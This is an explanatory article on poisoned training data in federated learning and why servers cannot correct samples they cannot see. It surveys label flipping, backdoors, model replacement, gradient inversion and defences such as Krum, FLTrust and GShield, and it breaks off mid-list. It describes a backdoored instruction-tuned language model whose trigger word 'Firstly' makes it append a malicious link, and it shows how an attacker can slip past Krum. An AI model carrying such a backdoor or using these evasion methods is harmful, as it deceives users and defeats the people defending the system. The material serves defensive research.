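# Correcting poisoned training samples in federated learning when the server cannot see them

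## How federated learning works and how poisoned samples enter it

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stay with their many owners, called clients, which may be hospitals, banks or people with phones. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends a server only its update, the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server combines the updates and never receives the training examples. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind. What people type and photograph would help to train a keyboard or a photo app, but much of it is too private to upload.

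Large companies have since used federated learning in their products and services. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of attacks, lists next-word and emoji prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, the personalisation of Apple's Siri, and credit rating for small enterprises at the Chinese bank WeBank.

Because the training data in federated learning stays with the clients, the server's operator cannot inspect it for tampering, as a developer who held all the data in one place could. How much this matters depends on how the server combines the clients' updates and on who inserted the poisoned samples.

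### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a typical round into five steps. The server selects some clients. They download the current model and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data, which changes its copy of the model. The server collects and aggregates the results. It then updates the shared model, which the next round uses as its starting point.

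The local training in the third step is ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The client cuts its data into small batches and, after each batch b, nudges the parameters w in the direction that reduces the error:

w ← w − η ∇ℓ(w; b)

Here ℓ is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is on the batch, ∇ℓ is its gradient, and η is the step size. The client may pass over its data several times before it sends its update to the server.

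For the aggregation, McMahan and colleagues proposed federated averaging, which remains the standard starting point. The new model is the average of the clients' models, weighted by how many samples each client holds:

w_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

In this formula wₖ stands for the parameters client k ended up with, nₖ for its number of samples, and n for the total. (The original pseudo-code prints the sum over every client in the federation, although only a fraction of them trains in each round; the sensible reading takes both the sum and n over the participants.)

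Suppose the model has a single parameter, currently 1.00, and three clinics take part. Clinic A holds 100 samples and returns 1.20. Clinic B holds 300 and returns 0.80. Clinic C holds 600 and returns 1.10. The new value, weighted by sample count, is 0.1 × 1.20 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 1.10 = 1.02. Averaging the updates (+0.20, −0.20 and +0.10) with the same weights gives the equivalent change of +0.02. A real model has millions or billions of parameters, and the server repeats this arithmetic for each.

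If every client takes exactly one step using all its data, averaging their models gives the same result as one step of gradient descent on the pooled data, because the weighted gradients add up to the gradient over all the data. This no longer holds when clients take many local steps, and McMahan and colleagues concede that averaging could then, in general, produce an arbitrarily bad model. In their experiment on handwritten digits, averaging two models that started from different random parameters gave a poor model, but when both started from the same parameters, the average had a lower loss than either one. This is why clients all download the same model at the start of each round. The extra local work reduces traffic, and their method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than sending a gradient after every step.

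The three clinics in the example disagreed, and real clients do too. Their data are usually heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), which means that the distribution differs from client to client. Avent and colleagues sort the differences into kinds:

- The inputs differ: people write the same word with a different slant.
- The labels differ in frequency: photographs of kangaroos come from Australia or from zoos.
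- The same label covers different inputs: parked cars in winter wear snow in some regions only.
- The same input gets different labels, because people disagree about the sentiment of a sentence or the likeliest next word.
- Some clients simply hold far more data than others.

So clinic B's downward pull may come from unusual patients or from bad data, and the number 0.80 is the same either way. The fourth kind of difference probably makes poisoned samples hardest to detect, because a client whose users honestly label things their own way can look statistically identical to one whose labels an attacker has changed.

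### Phones and institutions

The term "federated learning" covers two quite different arrangements. The clients are phones or other devices in cross-device learning and organisations in cross-silo learning. The figures below are typical values from Avent and colleagues.

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | a million to ten billion | 2 to 100 |
| Clients in one round | 50 to 5,000 | most of them |
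| How often one client takes part | probably once per model | round after round |
| Can the server address a particular client? | no | yes |
| Availability | a fraction at any time; 5% or more drop out of a round | almost always |

There is no strict upper limit on the number of institutions. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, also consider up to about a hundred, while *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for hundreds.

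The differences in the table make poisoned samples easier to investigate at an institution than on a phone, but they also give a single bad institution much more influence. An institution has a name, probably a contract, and staff who could go through its records if the other members asked them to. When a phone takes part only once and has no identifier, the server cannot build up a history of its behaviour, and nobody is going to ask its owner to review a year of text messages for suspicious examples. One of five equal hospitals carries 20% of the weight in every round, while one of a thousand equal phones carries 0.1% in a single round. An attacker in the cross-device setting therefore needs many phones, or a way to give one phone more than its share of the weight.

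### Poisoned data and falsified updates

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the 2025 edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, separates two ways of corrupting a model during training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training samples. In model poisoning, the attacker interferes with the model's parameters directly, which in federated learning means sending the server a malicious update.

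The simplest form of data poisoning is label flipping, which changes a sample's label and leaves the input alone. Zhang and colleagues describe three ways to choose the new label: pick one at random, always use the same one, or use the "inverse" of the original. With the ten digits, the inverse of 3 is 6 and the inverse of 0 is 9. Label flipping is crude, and according to NIST, an attacker who wants to degrade the whole model this way may need to poison a large share of the samples.

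A backdoor is a subtler attack, in which the attacker adds a feature, called the trigger, to some training inputs and pairs them with an output of the attacker's choice. In Avent and colleagues' example, the attacker puts a small visual mark on pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". The model learns that the mark means "bird" and handles everything else as before. In text, the trigger can be an ordinary word. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, use "Firstly". When a question contains that word, the model answers correctly and then invites the reader to click on a malicious link. Because the word is so common, innocent users will set off the backdoor themselves.

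Wrong labels do not reliably reveal poisoned samples either. In what the NIST taxonomy calls clean-label poisoning, the attacker does not control the labels and alters only the inputs. Such attacks typically need more poisoned samples, but they fit the many situations where someone else labels the data.

In model poisoning, the attacker manipulates the update directly, without using data. Suppose the operator of clinic A in the example, which carries a tenth of the weight, wants the shared parameter to be 3.00. Clinics B and C together contribute 0.24 + 0.66 = 0.90, so clinic A returns 21.00, and the server computes 0.1 × 21.00 + 0.90 = 3.00. The model replacement attack uses the same idea. The attacker trains a backdoored model and scales up the update until it outweighs all the others. The attacker rarely knows the right scaling factor, but Zhang and colleagues report that attackers can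 estimate it by trial and error. A value of 21 is easy to spot among values near 1, and more careful attackers keep their updates within the normal spread of the honest ones.

How long such damage lasts depends on the kind of federation. According to the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors mostly fade from a model when the compromised clients do not take part regularly, although an attacker can make them more durable by hiding them in parameters that the other clients hardly use. A compromised hospital that trains in every round can keep renewing its backdoor, whereas a single phone normally has only one chance to insert one.

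### The malicious client and the honest client

The choice of defence depends at least as much on who the attacker is and where they attack from as on whether they use data poisoning or model poisoning.

A malicious client is one the attacker controls. The attacker can falsify its data, its training, its update and the sample count that sets its weight. In NIST's vocabulary, the attacker has both "training data control" and "model control". Asking such a client to clean its data doesn't help, because it can falsely report that it has done so. It may also have no poisoned samples to clean, since clinic A needed none to send 21.00.

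An honest client with poisoned data follows the protocol exactly. The attacker is outside the federation and controls only the training samples that the client can be induced to collect. Zhao and colleagues study this in federated instruction tuning, where organisations jointly adapt a language model using example questions and answers. The organisations gather users' conversations, pay crowd workers, or download third-party collections. An attacker can plant samples in such sources for no more than $100, according to a figure Zhao and colleagues cite. A companion paper, *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), calls these attackers "malicious users" to distinguish them from malicious clients. Several clients may draw on the same sources, so the poison can end up interspersed, with many clients each holding a little of it among mostly clean data.

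The honest-client route, in which an honest operator takes in poisoned samples from outsiders, has also been used outside federated learning. The NIST taxonomy lists three incidents. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to spoil Gmail's spam filter. Somebody also submitted near-identical ransomware samples through a virus-sharing platform until the VirusTotal service misclassified that ransomware family. These incidents show that people do poison training data this way, but none involved a federated system, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happens in federated learning.

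Avent and colleagues argue, more or less, that an effective defence against falsified updates from an attacker who can see the model would necessarily stop data poisoning as well. This seems right for a single client, since a malicious client could deliberately send any update that poisoned data can produce. But defences against malicious clients commonly assume that only a few clients are bad, and Zhao and colleagues point out that poisoned samples spread thinly across many clients can break this assumption even when no client is malicious.

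The remedies for malicious and honest clients also differ. Expelling any client discards its clean data, and Zhao and colleagues note in the *ProtegoFed* paper that poisoned samples are usually only a small fraction of even a malicious client's data. The federation may have to accept that loss when a client is malicious, because it cannot rely on the client to remove the poisoned samples, but it may be able to avoid the loss when the client is honest. If 6 of clinic B's 300 samples are poisoned, expelling the clinic discards 294 clean samples and loses a partner that would have willingly removed the other 6.

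### Correcting samples and measuring success

Sample-level correction means finding the individual training examples that an attacker has altered, and deleting them, restoring their correct labels or giving them less weight in training. The client's clean examples stay in use. This correction requires access to the examples, but in federated learning the server has no access to clients' data and no control over them (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*).

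Researchers judge correction and its substitutes by two measures. Accuracy on clean inputs is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a backdoored model answered 47% of clean trivia questions correctly and gave the attacker's output on 94% of triggered ones.

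Attack success rate and clean accuracy should be read together. A server that ignored every update would have an excellent attack success rate, close to zero, but its model would have learned nothing. Clean accuracy alone is also a poor guide, because a competent backdoor barely changes it. It is sufficient for attacks that aim to degrade the model's overall performance, such as random label flipping, because they have no trigger to test and the damage they do is the drop in accuracy.

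Computing the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger. Experimenters know it because they planted it, but the operator of a real federation typically does not know what the trigger is, or whether there is one. A defence that lowers the rate to 1% in a paper has done so only for the triggers tested.

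## Why the server cannot correct individual samples

A developer who holds all the training data in one place can correct poisoned samples in several ways. Two of the older methods, relabelling by nearest neighbours and detection by spectral signatures, are simple enough to follow by hand and show fairly clearly what a federated server lacks.

### Correction when all the data sit in one place

Nearest-neighbour relabelling deals with flipped labels. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, start from the idea that an attacker who wants to do a lot of damage will flip the labels of samples that lie deep inside one class. The neighbours of such a sample mostly carry the correct label. The method therefore goes through the training set one sample at a time:

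1. Find the k samples whose features are closest to it.
2. Find the commonest label among those k samples, and the share of them that carry it.
3. If this share is at least η, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, give the sample that label. Otherwise leave it alone.

With k = 10 and η = 0.6, a handwritten 7 that an attacker has labelled "1" gets its "7" back if nine of its ten neighbours are labelled "7", because their 90% share exceeds the 60% threshold. With two classes, the most common label always has at least half the neighbours, so at η = 0.5 the method replaces every label with the local majority.

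Paudice and colleagues used that setting to defend a linear classifier trained on 100 samples, and tested it on breast cancer, handwritten digit (1s and 7s) and spam datasets. When the attacker flipped the 20% of labels chosen to do the most harm, the error rate rose by factors of 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5. Relabelling brought the error rate back to roughly its clean level, with a slight loss on the digits. On data without any poison, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels. The defender also needed a small validation set that the attacker could not alter to choose k.

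Spectral signatures deal with backdoors, and the remedy is to delete samples. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used triggers as small as one changed pixel. Their detector could not find these in the raw images, so they looked at the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each image. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train the network on all the data, poison included.
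2. For each label, record the activations R(xᵢ) of every sample xᵢ at a late layer.
3. Subtract the average activations R̄ for that label, and find the direction v along which the remainders vary most.
4. Give each sample the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
5. Delete the samples with the highest scores and retrain from scratch.

This works because the trigger strongly predicts the attacker's label, so training amplifies it. The activations of the poisoned samples end up far from those of the clean ones, which stretches the data in one direction. When Tran and colleagues added images of planes with a trigger to the images labelled "bird", the largest singular value, which measures the spread along v, rose from 1,194 to 1,613. The second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207.

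The experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In one of the harder cases, the attacker added 250 poisoned images and the attack success rate was 74.2%. The detector missed 57 of the 250, but after retraining the rate fell to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without any poison. In most of the other cases, the detector missed ten images or fewer. The defender has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples, and the method deletes 1.5 times that many from each label. With a limit of 250, it deletes 375 images per label, so at least 125 of each 375 are clean even if the detector makes no mistakes.

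### What a correction needs

Both methods need the sample itself, a signal for each sample, a reference for what clean data look like, and the ability to change the dataset.

| | Nearest-neighbour relabelling | Spectral signatures | Federated server |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample | features and label | input and label | stays with the client |
| A signal for each sample | labels of its neighbours | score along v | none; at best one update per client |
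| A reference for clean data | the local majority and a trusted validation set | the bulk of the samples with the same label | at best a small dataset of its own |
| Power to change the dataset | rewrites labels | deletes samples and retrains | can ignore a client but cannot edit its data |

The server fails on the first and last rows by design. It can leave out a client's update or ask the client to check its records. It could also add a cleaning step to the training program it sends out, but then the client does the correcting. That may work well when the client is honest, since clients can run detectors on their own data, but it fails when a malicious client skips the step. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes the same kind of score as spectral signatures for federated learning, but whoever computes it still needs the activations of all the samples in a class, and nobody can compute those without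 the samples.

The other two rows are less clear-cut. An update is computed from a client's samples, so perhaps the server could work backwards from the update to the samples. The server also receives updates from many clients, and might learn from the majority what clean data look like.

### Different samples can produce the same update

In general, an update does not determine the samples behind it. The model y = wx, with its single parameter w, is enough to show this. Client P holds the samples (1, 2) and (1, 0), where the first number is the input x and the second is the label y. Client Q holds (1, 1) twice. The loss is the average of (wx − y)² over the client's samples, so the gradient is the average of 2x(wx − y):

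P: ½ [2(w − 2) + 2(w − 0)] = 2w − 2

Q: ½ [2(w − 1) + 2(w − 1)] = 2w − 2

The two clients' gradients are equal at every w because every input is 1, so only the mean label affects the gradient, and that mean is 1 for both clients. If both start at w = 0 with a step size of 0.1 and use all their data at each step, they both move to 0.20, then to 0.36, and their weights stay equal however long they train. At w = 0, the per-sample gradients are −4 and 0 for client P, but −2 and −2 for client Q. A detector could use this difference, but averaging removes it before anything reaches the server.

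P's odd labels do no harm in this example because their errors cancel, but two clients can also send identical updates that do harm. Suppose 1 is the correct label, and compare a client that holds (1, 3) and (1, 1) with a client that holds (1, 2) twice. Both send 2w − 4, which pulls the model away from the correct value. The first client may have one poisoned sample, which it should delete, while the second may have nothing to delete because its users honestly label things differently. The server can see that the model is moving towards 2, but it cannot tell from the update which explanation is right.

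Training on small batches breaks the exact tie but does not solve the problem. If client P takes one step on (1, 2) and then one on (1, 0), it ends at 0.32. In the opposite order it ends at 0.40, and client Q ends at 0.36. But the server does not see the order, and a client with two samples of (1, 8/9) would also return 0.32.

Different images can produce nearly identical gradients in large models too. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct images from the gradients of a vision model that clients fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. From different random starting points, their search arrived at different images whose gradients nearly matched the real image's.

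### Secure aggregation hides the single updates as well

The discussion so far assumes that the server sees each client's update, but many designs hide these updates because they can leak private information. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model with a parameter for each word in the vocabulary. Only the parameters for words the user has recently typed get a non-zero gradient, so anyone who reads the update can list those words. Federated averaging needs only the sum of the updates and the total number of samples, so secure aggregation gives the server these totals and hides each client's values.

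It works by adding random masks that cancel. Suppose client A's update is 20 and client B's is 30, and that all arithmetic is modulo 100, so that only the last two digits count. The clients agree on a random number, say 57, which A adds and B subtracts:

A sends 20 + 57 = 77

B sends 30 − 57 = −27, which is 73 modulo 100

The server adds 77 and 73, gets 150, and keeps 50, which is the correct sum of 20 and 30. It cannot recover the 20, because updates of 5 and 45 with a mask of 72 would have produced the same two messages, and every mask is equally likely. With more clients, each pair shares its own mask, which one client adds and the other subtracts. Real updates are lists of decimal numbers, which the clients first scale and round to integers.

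In practice, phones drop out. If B's message never arrives, A's mask stays in the sum and ruins it. In Bonawitz and colleagues' full protocol, clients give one another encrypted pieces of their secrets so that those who remain can help the server remove the leftover masks. The protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the clients. With 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. In a later version, SecAgg+, each client shares masks with only a few others. According to *DisAgg* (2026), this reduces the server's total overhead from the order of N² to N log N for N clients.

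This makes poison much harder to find. In the earlier example with three clinics, clinic A returned 21.00 when the others returned values near 1. With secure aggregation, the server receives only the weighted average, which has jumped from 1.00 to 3.00. The jump may well indicate an attack, but it doesn't show which clinic is responsible. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that hiding the local models lets an attacker submit any erroneous parameters. Plain secure aggregation therefore also prevents much of the filtering of whole clients that a server could otherwise use.

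### Reconstructing samples from updates

The model y = wx understates what the server can learn from an update, because its update is a single number. A real update contains millions of numbers, sometimes more than the batch of samples used to compute it. Researchers have used this to recover training samples from updates, a technique called gradient inversion. If an attacker can do this, an honest server presumably could too, and could then check the recovered samples for poison.

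In the usual form, the server starts with a random guess at the client's input, computes the gradient that guess would produce, and adjusts the guess until its gradient matches the one the client sent. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with two alternatives. Plain matching needs only the gradient but produces poor images. Adding an image generator can improve them but requires extras such as a suitable pre-trained generator or additional data. Analytic attacks compute the inputs with a formula and can give good results, but in the versions the paper tested, the server had to tamper with the model, which clients can detect.

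Larger batches make matching harder. Guo and colleagues derived an upper bound on the reconstruction error in which one term grows with the square root of the batch size, so going from 1 sample to 64 multiplies that term by eight. The proof assumes a strongly convex matching problem, which is optimistic for a neural network. They also found that ordinary federated averaging, with its several local steps, resists this kind of attack by itself.

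For modern vision models, even an update computed from a single image may be safe from plain matching. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on five models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The server did not tamper with the model, but it saw individual updates without secure aggregation, each computed from one image, and knew the correct label. Only one model, Swin-T, yielded a partial picture with recognisable structure. The result does not cover servers that tamper with the model or that already have a good generator for the client's kind of data.

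It does not cover all architectures either. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) recovers whole batches exactly, labels included, from a single gradient. The method requires a first layer in which every neuron is connected to every input and outputs zero unless its total input is positive. If just one sample x in the batch activates a neuron, the gradient of the neuron's weights is c·x for some number c, and the gradient of its bias (the constant it adds) is c, so dividing the first by the second gives x. The server can then work out the label, subtract the sample's share from the whole gradient, and look for neurons that now have only one sample left, so each recovery can make others possible.

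The table gives the average share of samples recovered by a server that only observed honest training.

| Samples in the batch | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 99.7% | 100% | 48.4% |
| 128 | 94.7% | 100% | 1.7% |
| 256 | 17.5% | 24.7% | 0.2% |

These results are much stronger than most earlier work would suggest. *ARES* (2026) puts the usual limit of earlier matching attacks at batches below 64. But the results come from a small two-layer network with random initial weights, and the client sends the gradient of a single batch. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave to future work both federated averaging and the convolutional first layers common in image models. *SPEAR++* (2025), another exact attack on the same type of layer, claims to work under federated averaging, so several local steps may not reliably protect such networks.

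A server can reconstruct samples better if it manipulates the model. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi adjusted the biases of the first layer using one batch of similar data, and recovered more than 90% of the samples on many datasets at batch sizes of several hundred. Badiya and colleagues had the server prescribe extra trainable parameters that record where each patch of an image belongs, which made their reconstructions much more faithful. Whether the server can see a sample therefore depends on the architecture, the batch size, the local training and how much it manipulates the model.

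Secure aggregation makes inversion harder without ruling it out. If ten clients each contribute the gradient of 128 samples, the sum is equivalent to the gradient of one batch of 1,280. At a batch size of 1,024, the passive attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered only 0.7% of the ImageNet samples. Small federations get less protection. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) tested a dishonest server on the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B and found that aggregated gradients still leaked enough for its attack. According to *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025), a malicious server could recover all the data behind secure aggregation given enough rounds, but it might not be able to tell which client each sample came from. Without that information, a server that finds a poisoned sample doesn't know which client to ask to remove it.

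Even where inversion works, a defence built on it would defeat the purpose of federated learning. To find 6 poisoned samples among clinic B's 300, the server would have to reconstruct the other 294 patients' records too, so the clinic might as well have uploaded them. In Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's experiments, atypical samples were reconstructed first. In a hospital, those could well be the patients with rare conditions, who are the easiest to identify. Clients would also have good reason to block the reconstruction. Guo and colleagues advise them to use larger batches, take several local steps and check the model they receive for tampering, but these measures would disable the defence as well as inversion attacks.

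The possibility of reconstruction alone can end a project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection concluded that the model weights might expose patient information through gradient inversion, and the providers did not extend the project. Valadi and colleagues add that the Swedish regulatory stance has since become more favourable, but the regulator still seems very unlikely to accept a system that reconstructs patient information on purpose.

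Reconstructing samples from client updates also has technical problems. A blurred reconstruction would probably not show a one-pixel trigger. A malicious client can send an update that matches harmless samples it never trained on, or one that matches no samples at all. Even if the server identified a poisoned sample, it would have to rely on the client to delete it.

### Rare samples and poisoned samples

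Even if the server could see a signal for every sample, it would still need to know what clean data look like, which is difficult when the data are heterogeneous.

Spectral signatures depend on the poisoned samples being much further from the clean ones than the clean ones are from each other. Tran and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the method to work, which is that the squared distance between the averages of the two groups is at least 6σ²/ε. Here ε is the poisoned share of a label's data, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. The required squared distance is 60σ² when 10% of the samples are poisoned and 600σ² when 1% are. It also increases when the clean samples are more varied, because that raises σ². An attacker may not need to poison a large share. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports a 100% attack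 success rate in models trained on program code with only 1% of the data poisoned.

Some variety within a class is harmless. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", to see whether the mixture would confuse the detector. When the attacker labelled cars as pets, the detector still removed every poisoned image. But cats and dogs were both common, and the detector had access to all the images. A rare group of samples at a single client is a much harder case.

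A hospital might have three patients with a rare disease and 300 with a common one that looks similar. With k = 10, at least eight of each rare patient's ten nearest neighbours have the common disease, so nearest-neighbour relabelling at η = 0.6 would wrongly change all three labels. If ten such hospitals pooled their records, the 30 rare patients might form their own cluster and keep their labels. Federated learning prevents this pooling, so each hospital has only its own three cases to compare, and the server that connects the hospitals cannot see any of them.

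A clean dataset held by the server would help only partly, because it would show whether an update improves the model only on the kinds of data it contains. An update from the only clinic that treats a certain disease may score badly on it, and so may an update from a clinic with poisoned records. If the server removed both, the model would get worse for patients with that disease, who are absent from the other clinics' data and whom a wider federation should help.

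In 2024 NIST and the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit published a series of posts on privacy-preserving federated learning, which adds protections such as secure aggregation to the basic method. The unit's post *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* says that the organisation training the model cannot assess the quality of the data, or even know whether they have the right format. It also says that an honest client with poor data often cannot be told apart from a malicious one.

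The post interviewed researchers who had won prizes in a British and American competition for such systems. Xiaowei Huang and Yi Dong of the University of Liverpool say that the server has no benchmark for judging whether a client is trustworthy, because the clients' data differ and nobody knows the overall distribution. Sikha Pentyala of the University of Washington Tacoma says that data scientists spend much of their time cleaning data and filling in missing values, and that there is very little research on how to do this when nobody can look at another site's records. If an operator cannot detect that one hospital has recorded weights in pounds and another in kilograms, it is unlikely to find a few carefully disguised samples.

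The competition did not test any of this, so a good result in it is no evidence that a system can cope with poisoning. The organisers supplied clean data in an agreed format, distributed them identically among the participants and included no poisoned samples. Another post in the series, the unit's *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), quotes Mat Weldon of the UK's Office for National Statistics as saying that it is easier to design a new federated system than to test one by attacking it.

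The post on data pipelines gives a more hopeful view of methods that check clients' contributions without revealing the data, predicting that they would move from research into practice within a few years. Cryptographic proofs and hardware enclaves can make such checks possible, but the server's operator still cannot read the samples.

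## Filtering or down-weighting whole clients

The server cannot edit a client's samples, but it decides how much each client's update counts. It can leave an update out, give it a small weight, or replace the average with a rule that a few extreme updates cannot move far. None of these methods can remove anything smaller than a client's whole update for one round. Researchers designed most of them against malicious clients, assuming that such clients are a minority and that their updates look different from honest ones.

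### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

Three early rules require only the updates. Let g₁, …, gₙ be the updates of n clients, at most f of which are malicious. The definitions below follow the benchmark paper by Zhang and colleagues.

Krum looks for the update with the closest neighbours. It gives each update a score, which is the sum of the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, N(i):

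s(i) = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², summed over the j in N(i)

The update with the lowest score becomes the global update, and the server discards the others. A variant called Multi-Krum averages the few updates with the lowest scores.

The coordinate-wise median handles each parameter separately. For parameter j, it takes the middle one of the n values:

median(g₁[j], …, gₙ[j])

The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. It sorts the n values, drops a share β of them at each end, and averages the rest:

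TM[j] = 1 / ((1 − 2β)n) · Σ g₍ᵢ₎[j], summed from i = βn + 1 to n − βn

Here g₍ᵢ₎[j] is the i-th smallest value of parameter j.

Suppose the model has one parameter and five clients send the updates 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 10. The server assumes that one of them is an attacker. The ordinary mean is 14.1 / 5 = 2.82, which is more than twice the largest honest update. Krum compares each update with its 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 nearest neighbours:

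| Update | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 + 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 75.69 + 79.21 | 154.90 |

Krum therefore returns 1.1. The median is also 1.1, and the trimmed mean, with one value cut at each end, is (1.0 + 1.1 + 1.3) / 3 = 1.13. All three results are close to the honest clients' average of 1.03. If the attacker sent a million instead of 10, the ordinary mean would rise to about 200,000, but these three results would stay the same.

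Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, and the server must know an upper bound on f. The median and the trimmed mean require 2f + 1 < n, and the trimmed mean also needs a β at least as large as the attackers' share. With five clients, each rule can tolerate one attacker. Zhang and colleagues note that all three rules also assume that clients hold equal amounts of similarly distributed data, an assumption few real federations satisfy.

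The server can easily reject an update of 10. In the attack from A Little Is Enough, the attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates and stays within that spread. In the example, the honest updates have a mean of 1.03 and a standard deviation of 0.22, so the attacker might send 1.24. This value lies between 1.1 and 1.3 and has a Krum score of 0.023, while the score of 1.1 is now 0.030. Krum therefore picks the attacker's update and discards all the honest ones. The median stays at 1.1 and the trimmed mean is 1.11. The effect on this single value looks small, but a real attacker can push millions of parameters slightly the wrong way in every round.

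### Similarity, a clean dataset and past behaviour

The distances between updates in a single round are only one kind of evidence about a client. FoolsGold, FLTrust and FLDetector use others.

FoolsGold looks for clients that resemble each other too closely. It is a defence against an attacker who runs many clients at once. When data are heterogeneous, honest clients pull the model in different directions, while clients under one attacker's control tend to pull the same way. The server adds up each client's updates over the rounds and compares the totals by cosine similarity:

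cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

FoolsGold compares clients' updates by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. It uses only the parameters of the output layer, which affect the predictions most directly, and gives less weight to clients whose updates are very similar to those of others. Its weakness is that honest clients with similar data also send similar updates. Two hospitals that unknowingly bought the same poisoned collection of records might be mistaken for colluding attackers. Down-weighting them would reduce the damage, but also the influence of their clean data.

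FLTrust relies on a small clean dataset that the server holds. In every round, the server trains on this dataset and obtains its own update g₀. Each client's trust score depends on how well its update gᵢ agrees with g₀ in direction:

Sᵢ = max(0, cos θᵢ), where θᵢ is the angle between gᵢ and g₀

The server then rescales every update to the length of g₀ and takes an average weighted by trust:

g = (1 / Σⱼ Sⱼ) · Σᵢ Sᵢ · (|g₀| / |gᵢ|) · gᵢ

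Suppose FLTrust is training a model with two parameters, and the server's own update is (1, 0). Client A sends (0.8, 0.6), which has a length of 1 and a trust score of 0.8. Client B sends (−3, 0), which points the opposite way and scores 0. Client C sends (6, 8), which has a length of 10 and scores 0.6, and the server shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The average, weighted by trust score, is (0.71, 0.69). The length of client C's update gives it no extra influence, but the update still shifts the second parameter, which the server's own update leaves unchanged, because FLTrust rejects only updates that are at right angles to the server's or point away from it.

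FLTrust does not need an honest majority of clients, because it uses the server's own data to decide how much to trust each one. Those data are hard to get because they should resemble the clients' data, which the server has never seen.

FLDetector, as described in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), predicts each client's model from past models and flags clients whose real models differ strongly from the prediction over several rounds. This requires clients that take part repeatedly, so it suits hospitals better than phones that take part once. It also seems better suited to detecting malicious clients than honest ones with poisoned data, because a hospital that has trained on the same poisoned records since the first round may behave quite predictably.

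### Three newer ways to find a reference

FLTrust's clean dataset is such an awkward requirement that several recent methods try to obtain a reference for honest behaviour in some other way.

Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, take it from the beginning of training. They assume that no attacker is active during the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds. In each of these rounds, the server compares the last-layer gradients of the clients by cosine similarity, divides the clients into two clusters and keeps the denser one. It records the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the similarity scores in that cluster. Later on, it accepts client i only if the client's score simᵢ satisfies

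|simᵢ − μ| / σ ≤ z

for a fixed threshold z. The tests used 50 clients with heterogeneous data, half of whom took part in each round. Between 5% and 25% of the clients were malicious and relabelled one class as another. The main measure was recall on the attacked class, the share of its examples that the model still recognised.

With 25% malicious clients and five clean opening rounds, GShield had a recall of 92.3% on clothing images, compared with 88.8% for the trimmed mean, 83.5% for the median and 80.5% for Krum. On one of two network-intrusion datasets, GShield's recall was about 77%, while all three older rules fell below 1%. With fifteen clean rounds, its lead on the clothing images shrank to between one and four percentage points. The longer clean start evidently helped every method, but a real operator cannot easily guarantee one.

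In EnCAgg, the server instead knows at least two clients that are certainly honest. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, proceed as follows:

1. Project all the updates onto the two directions in which they vary most.
2. Use the distance between two of the known honest clients as a radius, and group updates that lie within this radius of one another.
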